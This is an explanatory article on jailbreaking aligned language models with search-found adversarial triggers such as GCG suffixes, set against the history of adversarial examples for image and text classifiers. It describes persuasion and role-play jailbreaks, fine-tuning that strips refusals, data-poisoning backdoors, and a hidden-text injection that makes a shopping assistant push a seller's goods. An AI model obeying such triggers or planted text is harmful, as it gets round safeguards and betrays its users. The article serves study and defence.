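# Jailbreaking aligned language models with adversarial triggers, and how it differs from adversarial examples in vision

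## What does it mean to jailbreak a language model with an adversarial trigger?

An adversarial trigger is a string of tokens (words and word fragments) that makes a language model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker uses a computer program to search for the string, then pastes it before or after the request. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusals, and people can also write jailbreaks by hand.

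The technique became prominent in 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The paper introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that reliably found triggers for chat models. They ran the search on small models with publicly downloadable weights, but some of the resulting strings also got the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to give forbidden answers.

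Jailbreaking a language model with an adversarial trigger builds on an idea older than chatbots, the adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a neural network behave wrongly. Most of the early work on adversarial examples concerned slightly altered images that fool image classifiers, according to *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023).

### How a chat model learns to refuse

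A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Many tokens are whole words, and others are pieces of words that may or may not match the way a linguist would divide them. If the input is $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the model supplies $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of each candidate for position $n+1$. To produce a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

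$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, including the user's. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. Given such a request, the model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "Sorry" as the first token and 0.01 to "Sure". If the next three tokens of a helpful opening that starts with "Sure" each have a probability of 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.007. The refusal comes entirely from these probabilities, and no separate mechanism blocks the recipe. A trigger for this model would be a string that, when added to the request, shifts enough probability from "Sorry" to "Sure" to make the helpful opening likely.

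The lopsidedness comes from the later stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, or weights, to improve its next-token predictions. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for this. Internet text contains few pairs of instructions and answers, and a model that imitates this text faithfully also reproduces its bias and profanity.

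Developers then align the model, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the next-token training on examples of good behaviour, including polite refusals. The examples can be few and can come from another model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes one dataset with only a few hundred safety demonstrations, and classes the open models Vicuna and Koala as imitations that learned to refuse from the replies of larger aligned models. In preference optimisation, people judge which of several replies is better, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a learned reward score, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons directly. Meta used preference optimisation to align its Llama 2 chat models, and Google used it for Gemma.

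"Aligned" has a narrow sense in this literature. Zou and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean only the effort to keep models from generating harmful content, not the wider project of fitting AI systems to human values. A somewhat fuller standard is that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) points out that these norms conflict, because refusing a risky instruction is unhelpful to the person who gave it. An aligned model has therefore learned both to comply and to refuse, and its input determines which it does.

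### What the user can and cannot write

A chatbot user writes only part of what the model reads. The application inserts the user's message into a chat template, which usually starts with a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions. Next come a marker that opens the user's turn, the message itself, and another marker that shows where the model's reply begins. Carlini and colleagues write this as $P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post}$, where $X$ is the user's message and the bars mean "followed by". The attacker chooses $X$ but cannot change $P_{pre}$ or $P_{post}$.

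The chat template always inserts a closing marker between the user's message and the model's reply, so the closest a user can get to the reply is the end of their message. Some earlier work on searching for prompts had assumed that the attacker controlled the tokens immediately before the model's output. Carlini and colleagues objected that this assumption makes an attack much easier and does not match how chatbots work. A trigger at the end of the user's message is called an adversarial suffix. Zou and colleagues used this placement, leaving the original request unchanged before the trigger.

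An attack's success can depend heavily on where the adversarial tokens are placed. Carlini and colleagues tested an older search method, ARCA, on LLaMA, a model without alignment training. ARCA elicited toxic words in 2 percent of attempts when the tokens came before the user's question and in 61 percent when they came after it. Against the aligned model Vicuna, ARCA mostly failed in both positions.

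### How widely authors use the word "jailbreak"

The word "jailbreak" comes from owners of iPhones and Sony's PlayStation Portable, who removed limits the manufacturer had built into their devices, usually to install software of their choice. Security specialists class this as privilege escalation, which means gaining powers the system was supposed to withhold. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A model has no user accounts or administrator password, so the paper uses "privilege" to mean things the model can do but does not, because its training or the application's system prompt rules them out.

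Papers disagree about whether a jailbreak has to overcome the model's own safety training or can overcome any restriction on its outputs. For example, a restaurant's system prompt might forbid its booking assistant to discuss wine, and a customer might word a question so that the assistant recommends a Riesling anyway. *The Promptware Kill Chain* would call this a jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would too. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and it counts system prompts among those restrictions. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), would not call it a jailbreak, because it defines a jailbreak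 as an attack on the model's own safety training and the customer got around only the restaurant's rule.

The narrowest definition is also the most exact. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a different survey of the same type, begin with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the aligned model $M_a$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to it and sends the result:

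$$P_j = \mathcal{T}(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M_a(P_j)$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $\text{Judge}(R, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. With an adversarial suffix $s$, the transformation $\mathcal{T}$ only appends $s$ to the request, so $P_j = P_{harm} \,\|\, s$.

The judge compares the reply with the original request and is not given the transformed one because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the transformation may change the wording too much for a comparison of intent. Using the original request also helps in work on triggers. Zou and colleagues observe that a suffix could make a model sound agreeable by telling it to forget the question and tell a joke. That reply would comply but give the attacker nothing, and a judge that compares it with the original request would count the attack as a failure.

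### Persuasion and search

The first chatbot jailbreaks came from people who were good at talking their way past rules. Some told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying harmful output and needed examples of what a model should never write. Carlini and colleagues compare this to social engineering, which in security means tricking a person into giving access. Other users invented characters for the model to play. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts such techniques into seven families, including impersonation and fiction, persuasion, and encoding.

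Vassilev and colleagues trace the hand-made attacks to two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. An attacker exploits competing objectives by using the model's tendency to follow instructions to override its tendency to refuse, for example by ordering it to start with an affirmative phrase or to stay in the role of a character who never declines. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The model may therefore be able to interpret a request in Morse code or a less common language without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

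A trigger is a string of tokens found by search, with no argument or story in it. The GCG search starts with a row of filler such as exclamation marks, swaps tokens, and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search doesn't select for meaning, so the result is often gibberish to a human reader. Meade and colleagues note that people who test models by hand are therefore unlikely to come across it. Carlini and colleagues likewise say they made no effort to keep their own optimised inputs meaningful.

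Triggers are often gibberish, but a search that penalizes improbable text can find ones that look more like ordinary prose. Other jailbreaks can be automated too, since a language model can draft, test and revise persuasive prompts with no human involved. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a better criterion, the level at which the attack is built. Token-level attacks search over individual tokens, while prompt-level attacks work with the meaning of a whole message, whether a person or a model writes it. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 23 operate only on whole prompts, eight only on tokens, and three on both. Triggers are therefore a minority among published jailbreaks, and a few of the token-level attacks only shuffle or reverse text without looking for a trigger.

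The term "trigger" is also ambiguous. It dates to 2019, when Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find token sequences that forced a chosen output from earlier language models. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "universal adversarial trigger" for a prefix or suffix that works regardless of the rest of the input. Meade and colleagues call any sequence the search returns an "adversarial trigger" and test how broadly it works. The looser usage is more practical, since nobody can know how widely a string works before trying it.

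### What a trigger leaves unchanged

A trigger bypasses a model's alignment training for one input but does not reverse it, because a prompt leaves the weights that training altered unchanged. Millière explains that the parameters are "frozen" once training ends, and they change only if someone trains the model further. The weights that produce the forbidden answer when the trigger is present will therefore produce a refusal again in a fresh conversation without it. The comparison with phones fails here, because a jailbroken phone has modified software and stays jailbroken.

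"Reversing" better describes fine-tuning attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues list as "fine-tuning circumvention". The attacker trains the model further, using either a downloaded copy or a developer's fine-tuning service, until it stops refusing. Free software can now strip refusals from some open-weight models within minutes by editing the weights directly. A model changed in either way answers plain requests from anybody, with no special string. Xu and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their evaluation. They also leave out prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, because they want to measure weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

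Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial triggers because the literature on them also uses the word "trigger". In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training, typically by slipping doctored documents into the data, so that the model learns to react to a particular phrase. As few as 250 documents can be enough. Vassilev and colleagues note that the phrase can then act as a jailbreak for any request. The two attacks look the same from outside, since in both an odd string gets the model to give a forbidden answer. But a backdoor attacker chooses the phrase in advance, whereas an adversarial trigger works on a model nobody has tampered with, and the attacker has to use whatever string a search finds. Cleaner training data would therefore protect against backdoors, but it would not obviously help against adversarial triggers.

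### Prompt injection

Jailbreaking also differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. Willison (2024), a software developer who helped popularise the term "prompt injection", complained about this habit and had earlier faulted NIST for classifying jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The agency's 2025 edition distinguishes them more carefully, defining a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack and treating direct prompt injection as a subset of such attacks.

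Jailbreaks usually differ from prompt injections most clearly in who attacks whom. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the developer forbids, whereas in the most worrying form of prompt injection the user is the victim. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, imagine a shopper whose browser assistant reads product pages, and a seller who hides text on one page to make the assistant recommend the seller's goods. The shopper asked for nothing improper, and the assistant may not have written anything its safety training prohibits.

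But users can also inject prompts, so the attacker's identity does not settle every case. Damianakis and Psounis propose a test that does, defining jailbreaks by their goal and target and prompt injection by how it works. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. An attack can be either one or both. For example, a user who makes a translation tool write code has injected a prompt without jailbreaking anything, while a role-play that extracts forbidden content from a bare model is only a jailbreak, because there is no system prompt to override.

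A string found by search can be used for either jailbreaking or prompt injection, and Damianakis and Psounis include meaningless token sequences in their catalogue of injections. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a user attacking a chatbot has no need for stealth, so the string can be gibberish. Someone who plants text in another person's email may face stricter limits.

### Terms for describing an attack

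A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. A trigger is universal if it works on many different requests to one model, and it transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker built it on. Transfer matters especially to black-box attackers, because they can search for a trigger on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Papers sometimes use "universal" for both properties. "Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal", by Meade and colleagues, uses the word in its title to mean that triggers fail to transfer.

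The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that succeed according to a stated test. Zou and colleagues searched replies for telltale phrases. Meade and colleagues found phrase-matching brittle and preferred a judge model, a second language model that classifies replies as harmful or not. They also subtracted the rate of harmful replies without a trigger, since some models comply with unsafe instructions anyway. Averaged over five sets of unsafe instructions, Koala-7B gave harmful answers to about 20 percent without a trigger, Vicuna-7B to 12 percent, and Llama2-7B-Chat to none.

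## How do adversarial examples fool image classifiers?

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to score every label, such as "panda" or "ostrich", on a fixed list. It then outputs the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a wrong label gets the highest score.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards a mistake, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. A single change has almost no effect, but a photograph contains thousands of pixel values, and the effects add up.

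### The discovery

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of adversarial inputs to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave the message readable. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, so a spammer could offset suspicious words by adding words common in legitimate mail. Many papers date the field to 2014, when altered images first attracted wide attention, but *Wild Patterns* calls this a misconception.

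*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. These classifiers compute a score that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attack starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient of the score downhill in small steps. If a step takes the input more than a set distance from the original, the attack moves it back to that distance.

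They first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, using a linear support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier older than deep learning. The program altered a "3" until the SVM classified it as a "7", although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

In a more realistic test, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that look for malware in PDF files by counting keywords. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attack only added keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear SVM. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool, because their score is nearly flat over large regions, which made the search stop after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the search objective that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones. The attack on the networks became much more successful, so their apparent robustness had come partly from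 a weak search.

Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

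The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem approximately with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. One of their targets was AlexNet, which had made deep learning popular for images a year earlier. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

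In a comparison of adversarial changes with random noise, a network still classified 51 percent of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although those were easy to read. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data.

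Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats the discoveries by Biggio and Szegedy and their colleagues as concurrent. Biggio's group published first, but Goodfellow, who co-authored Szegedy's paper, has a 2012 email that mentions Szegedy's work.

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a deep network built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. They added a pattern that looks like coloured static, scaled down until it changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence, though the two photographs look the same to a person. When given the pattern alone, GoogLeNet's top label was "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2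 percent confidence, so the pattern was not itself a faint image of a gibbon.

### The formal problem

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to a picture $x$, and let $y$ be the true label. An attacker looks for a picture $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

and such that a person would still label $x'$ as $y$. Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the furthest the attacker may move from the original. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, as with the ostriches.

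A computer can check the three conditions in the formula but not what label a person would give the image, so researchers choose a budget small enough that the true label should not change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if the budget lets an attacker change every pixel value by more than half its range, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could then recover the label.

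The subscript $p$ indicates how to measure distance. Suppose an attacker changes 100 pixel values by 0.02 each:

| Measure | What it measures | Distance in this case |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | How many values changed | 100 |
| $\ell_1$ | The sum of the changes | 2 |
| $\ell_2$ | The straight-line distance | 0.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | The largest single change | 0.02 |

A tight limit on $\ell_0$ distance allows large changes to a few pixels, while a tight limit on $\ell_\infty$ distance allows faint changes to all of them. Biggio and colleagues limited the $\ell_1$ distance in their digit attack, Szegedy and colleagues minimised $\ell_2$, and the panda attack used $\ell_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built separate attacks for $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

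A typical $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, or about 3 percent of the range. Mądry and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still used it seven years later. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both used a budget of 0.3, or 30 percent of the range. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after larger changes.

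Even the smaller budget allows too many pictures for an attacker to try them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If each value can take 17 levels (the original and eight on either side), the budget permits about $10^{3780}$ different pictures. The attacker therefore needs some way to tell which way to change the values.

### How tiny changes add up

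A linear classifier is the easiest place to see why small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $s$. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ then turns the score into a probability. Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, gives an example with ten inputs:

| Input | Weight | Original value | Altered value |
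|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2nd | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3rd | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4th | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 5th | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6th | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7th | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8th | 1 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 9th | −1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10th | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The original inputs give a score of −3, so the classifier assigns a probability of about 5 percent to class 1. The attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.5 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.5. Each change adds 0.5 to the score. Together they add 5, which brings the score to 2 and the probability to 88 percent.

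A change of 0.5 is easy to notice among numbers this small, but pictures have many more inputs to spread the change over. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, moving each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the $\ell_\infty$ budget stays the same.

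Suppose a linear classifier for pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range, can raise the score by $0.0314 \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.8$. A picture that started at −3 then scores 1.8, and the probability rises from 5 percent to 86 percent.

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel out when each value is raised or lowered at random. The adversarial change is about 55 times as effective (the square root of 3,072), so a classifier can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a much fainter adversarial change.

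The effect is just as strong in real linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary digits. Adversarial perturbations with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate to 99 percent.

### The fast gradient sign step

In a deep network, the harmful direction varies from picture to picture, so the attacker can compute the gradient for the picture at hand. As Karpathy explains, this reverses ordinary training, which computes how to adjust the network's weights for a fixed picture. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same software to compute how to adjust the picture.

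Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The attacker wants a change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. For small changes, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i, \qquad \text{where } g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

The $\ell_\infty$ budget requires every $\delta_i$ to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each term of the sum contains only one $\delta_i$, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$, and if it is negative, the best choice is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. This gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

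$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by the maximum amount allowed. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and changes the image in the direction that lowers it.

The method needs only one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needs many. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it still made one neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers.

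Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks made of many linear pieces. The explanation predicts that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, but they lay on different pieces, and the networks were considerably less linear in the fast gradient sign direction than in random directions. The linear approximation is a good way to find adversarial examples, but it does not fully explain why deep networks have them. Later explanations involve the training data, including faint patterns that predict the label but people do not notice.

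A single step also has limits as an attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the fast gradient sign method produces error rates of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. Making the budget sixteen times as large hardly helps, presumably because the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what happens further away.

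### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues write a step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi$ returns the picture to the nearest permitted one if a step goes too far. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projection means clipping each pixel value to its permitted range. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$.

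Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original picture and the budget is 8 levels, so the attack must keep it between 92 and 108. The attack starts the pixel at a random value in that range, say 103. With a step size of 2, two upward steps take it to 105 and then 107. A third would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The other pixels have also changed by then, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign. If it has, the next step lowers the value to 106, a correction that a one-step attack could not make.

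Biggio and colleagues had already combined gradient steps with projection before 2017, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out that the same approach later produced adversarial images against deep networks. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that PGD works about as well as any attack based on gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were similar. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out rare altered pictures with much higher loss.

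The extra steps make the attack stronger in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them, and it classified 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. With a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1 percent under the one-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under twenty. Testing it only with the one-step attack would have overestimated its accuracy under the twenty-step attack by about ten percentage points.

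### Why images were convenient to study

An image file stores only 256 levels for each colour, but these are fine enough that an attacker can treat pixel values as continuous, follow the gradient in small steps, and round off at the end. Biggio and colleagues did not have this advantage with PDF files, where a keyword appears a whole number of times. A gradient step could lead to a file that cannot exist, so they proposed choosing the nearby allowed change that best matched the gradient's direction.

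Each image in a collection such as CIFAR-10 also has one correct label, and a picture of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change by 3 percent. A program can therefore count successful attacks by comparing the classifier's output with the stored label, without anyone checking the altered images. With malware, by contrast, the attacker must also make sure that the altered file still does its damage.

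Because the budget is a single number, researchers can compare the success rates of two attacks on the same pictures under the same limit, or plot a classifier's accuracy as the budget grows. However, it only crudely approximates human perception. Shifting a whole picture one pixel to the left is barely visible but can far exceed an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

Comparisons between attacks can still go wrong because an attack's score can depend on which software library's code is used. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 102 attacks on image classifiers, each scored by how close it came to the best known results. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26 percent with another's.

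## Why was text studied less than images?

Researchers who attacked text models before 2023 often described their subject as neglected. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, noted that work on adversarial examples for language was "more limited than in computer vision". Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, went further and wrote that very little research had dealt with text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, called the robustness of text classifiers "rarely studied".

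These remarks concern the natural language processing models of the time, which classified reviews as positive or negative, translated sentences or answered questions about a paragraph. In 2023 Zou and colleagues wrote instead about aligned chat models, claiming that a decade of papers on adversarial examples had brought "relatively little progress" on reliable attacks that get past alignment training.

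By 2020, researchers had published many papers on attacking text classifiers, though fewer than on attacking image classifiers. They published almost nothing on attacking aligned chat models before 2023, largely because few such models existed.

### Spam filters came first

Attacks on text are older than the famous attacks on images. In January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed at a spam conference at MIT that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a spam email to get it past another. Dalvi and colleagues described the same weakness in linear filters that year.

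Adding "good words" to spam is more like adding an adversarial trigger than altering a photograph. The spammer leaves the original message alone, and the extra words only have to influence the filter. Later, around 2007, some spammers also sent their text as images and blurred the words with random noise so that text-recognition software would fail.

Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep image networks in 2013. Comparable attacks on deep text models followed three or four years later. Huq and Pervin credit Papernot and colleagues (2016) with the first, while Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Jia and Liang (2017). Both surveys are about deep networks, so neither includes the attacks on spam filters.

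### What makes text harder to attack

Zhang and colleagues list three differences between attacking images and attacking text: text is discrete, people notice changes to it, and small changes can alter its meaning. Belinkov and Glass describe the attacker's usual problem as finding the closest input that gets a different label. An image attacker can use pixel distances and gradients to do this, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and a word cannot move slightly in the direction of a gradient.

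Attackers can partly get around the missing gradient, because a network first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers are continuous, so an attacker can follow a gradient through them. But the new numbers may not match any word, and substituting the nearest word can change the meaning. Yang and colleagues cite GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, in which the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly".

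Even a successful change may be easy to spot, since people can see a changed letter. Zhang and colleagues add that a spelling or grammar checker might correct the text before it reaches the model.

A deeper problem is that changing a word can change the meaning of the text. Yang and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "the food was", which "good" and "bad" complete equally fluently. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" and the classifier's output changes from positive to negative, the new label is correct, so the attacker has not fooled the classifier. Deleting "not" can have the same effect. Image attackers avoid this problem by keeping pixel changes small.

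Researchers have tried many substitutes for pixel distance. The ones that Zhang and colleagues list include the number of words changed, the number of character edits, and the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. None of these tracks meaning well, as some altered versions of "the food was good" show:

| Altered sentence | Words changed | Character edits | Jaccard similarity | Still favourable? |
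|---|---|---|---|---|
| the food was bad | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | No |
| the food was not good | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | No |
| the fodo was good | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | Yes, but misspelt |
| the meal was tasty | 2 | 9 | 0.33 | Yes |

By all three measures, "the meal was tasty" is the furthest from the original, yet it is the only version that keeps the meaning and contains no mistake. A limit on distance tight enough to exclude it would still allow both versions that reverse the meaning. Distances between embeddings partly reflect meaning, but they can still be small between opposites, as the neighbours of "expensive" show.

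Text attacks are harder to score than image attacks because a researcher may need people to judge whether the original label still applies. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites a re-examination of several published methods for altering text. For a significant share of the altered texts, the original label was no longer correct or human raters disagreed about it. In some of the attacks counted as successes, the model may therefore have labeled the altered text correctly.

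Wang and colleagues also note that image datasets all use the same range of pixel values, whereas text datasets can have different vocabularies. This difference matters more when adapting a model to a new language or subject than when attacking it.

Researchers on text also lacked shared tools. Huq and Pervin complained in their survey that NLP had no common benchmark for attacks and no standard toolbox, while image researchers had several toolboxes, including CleverHans and Foolbox. The seven papers they list on attacking text classifiers use nine datasets, which makes the results hard to compare. TextAttack, a library for running text attacks, appeared the same year as the survey. The shortage of tools was also partly a result of low interest, since researchers tend to build shared software once enough of them need it.

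A simpler reason is that pictures illustrate the problem well. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) mentions that image examples are easier to illustrate. Belinkov and Glass likewise remark that it is compelling to show an altered picture that looks just like its source. A reader can see at a glance that the panda misclassified as a gibbon still looks like a panda, but has to read two versions of a film review to see that they mean the same thing.

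### Attacks that try to keep the meaning

Despite these obstacles, researchers devised many attacks on text models between 2016 and 2021. Much of their effort went into changing a text without changing its meaning.

Papernot and colleagues (2016) closely followed the methods used for images. According to Huq and Pervin, they computed the Jacobian, a table of gradients that relates each output to each input, and used it to apply the fast gradient sign method to text. The altered sentences lost their original meaning and were ungrammatical because the procedure had no way to preserve meaning or grammar.

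Some attackers changed letters instead of words. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity. They put a dot or a space inside a toxic word, or swapped two of its letters, and the score fell even though people could still read the word. The attack needed no gradients or systematic search, and it worked on a service in public use.

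Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. They left the original text unchanged and added a sentence to the end. In one example, the paragraph says that Nikola Tesla moved to Prague in 1880, and the question asks which city he moved to that year. The attack takes the question, changes its details, invents an answer, and combines them into a statement such as "Edison moved to the city of Lyon in 1890." The right answer is still Prague because the new sentence doesn't contradict the paragraph, but a model that relies on matching words may answer Lyon. The attacks lowered the scores of all sixteen models tested.

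Yang and colleagues point out that the method for writing such sentences relies on human help and on about 50 handwritten rules to make them grammatical. A variant called AddAny doesn't require grammatical sentences. Blohm and colleagues (2018) adopted its strategy, starting with ten common English words and replacing each with whichever word most reduced the model's confidence. This is similar to the search for a trigger, although the goal was a wrong answer rather than a forbidden one.

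Alzantot and colleagues (2018) replaced words with near-synonyms. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The program keeps a population of altered versions of a text. To produce a new version, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a word at random and finds the word's nearest neighbours among the GloVe embeddings, which need adjusting beforehand to separate synonyms from antonyms.
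2. It uses a language model to discard neighbours that do not fit the context.
3. From the remaining words, it chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

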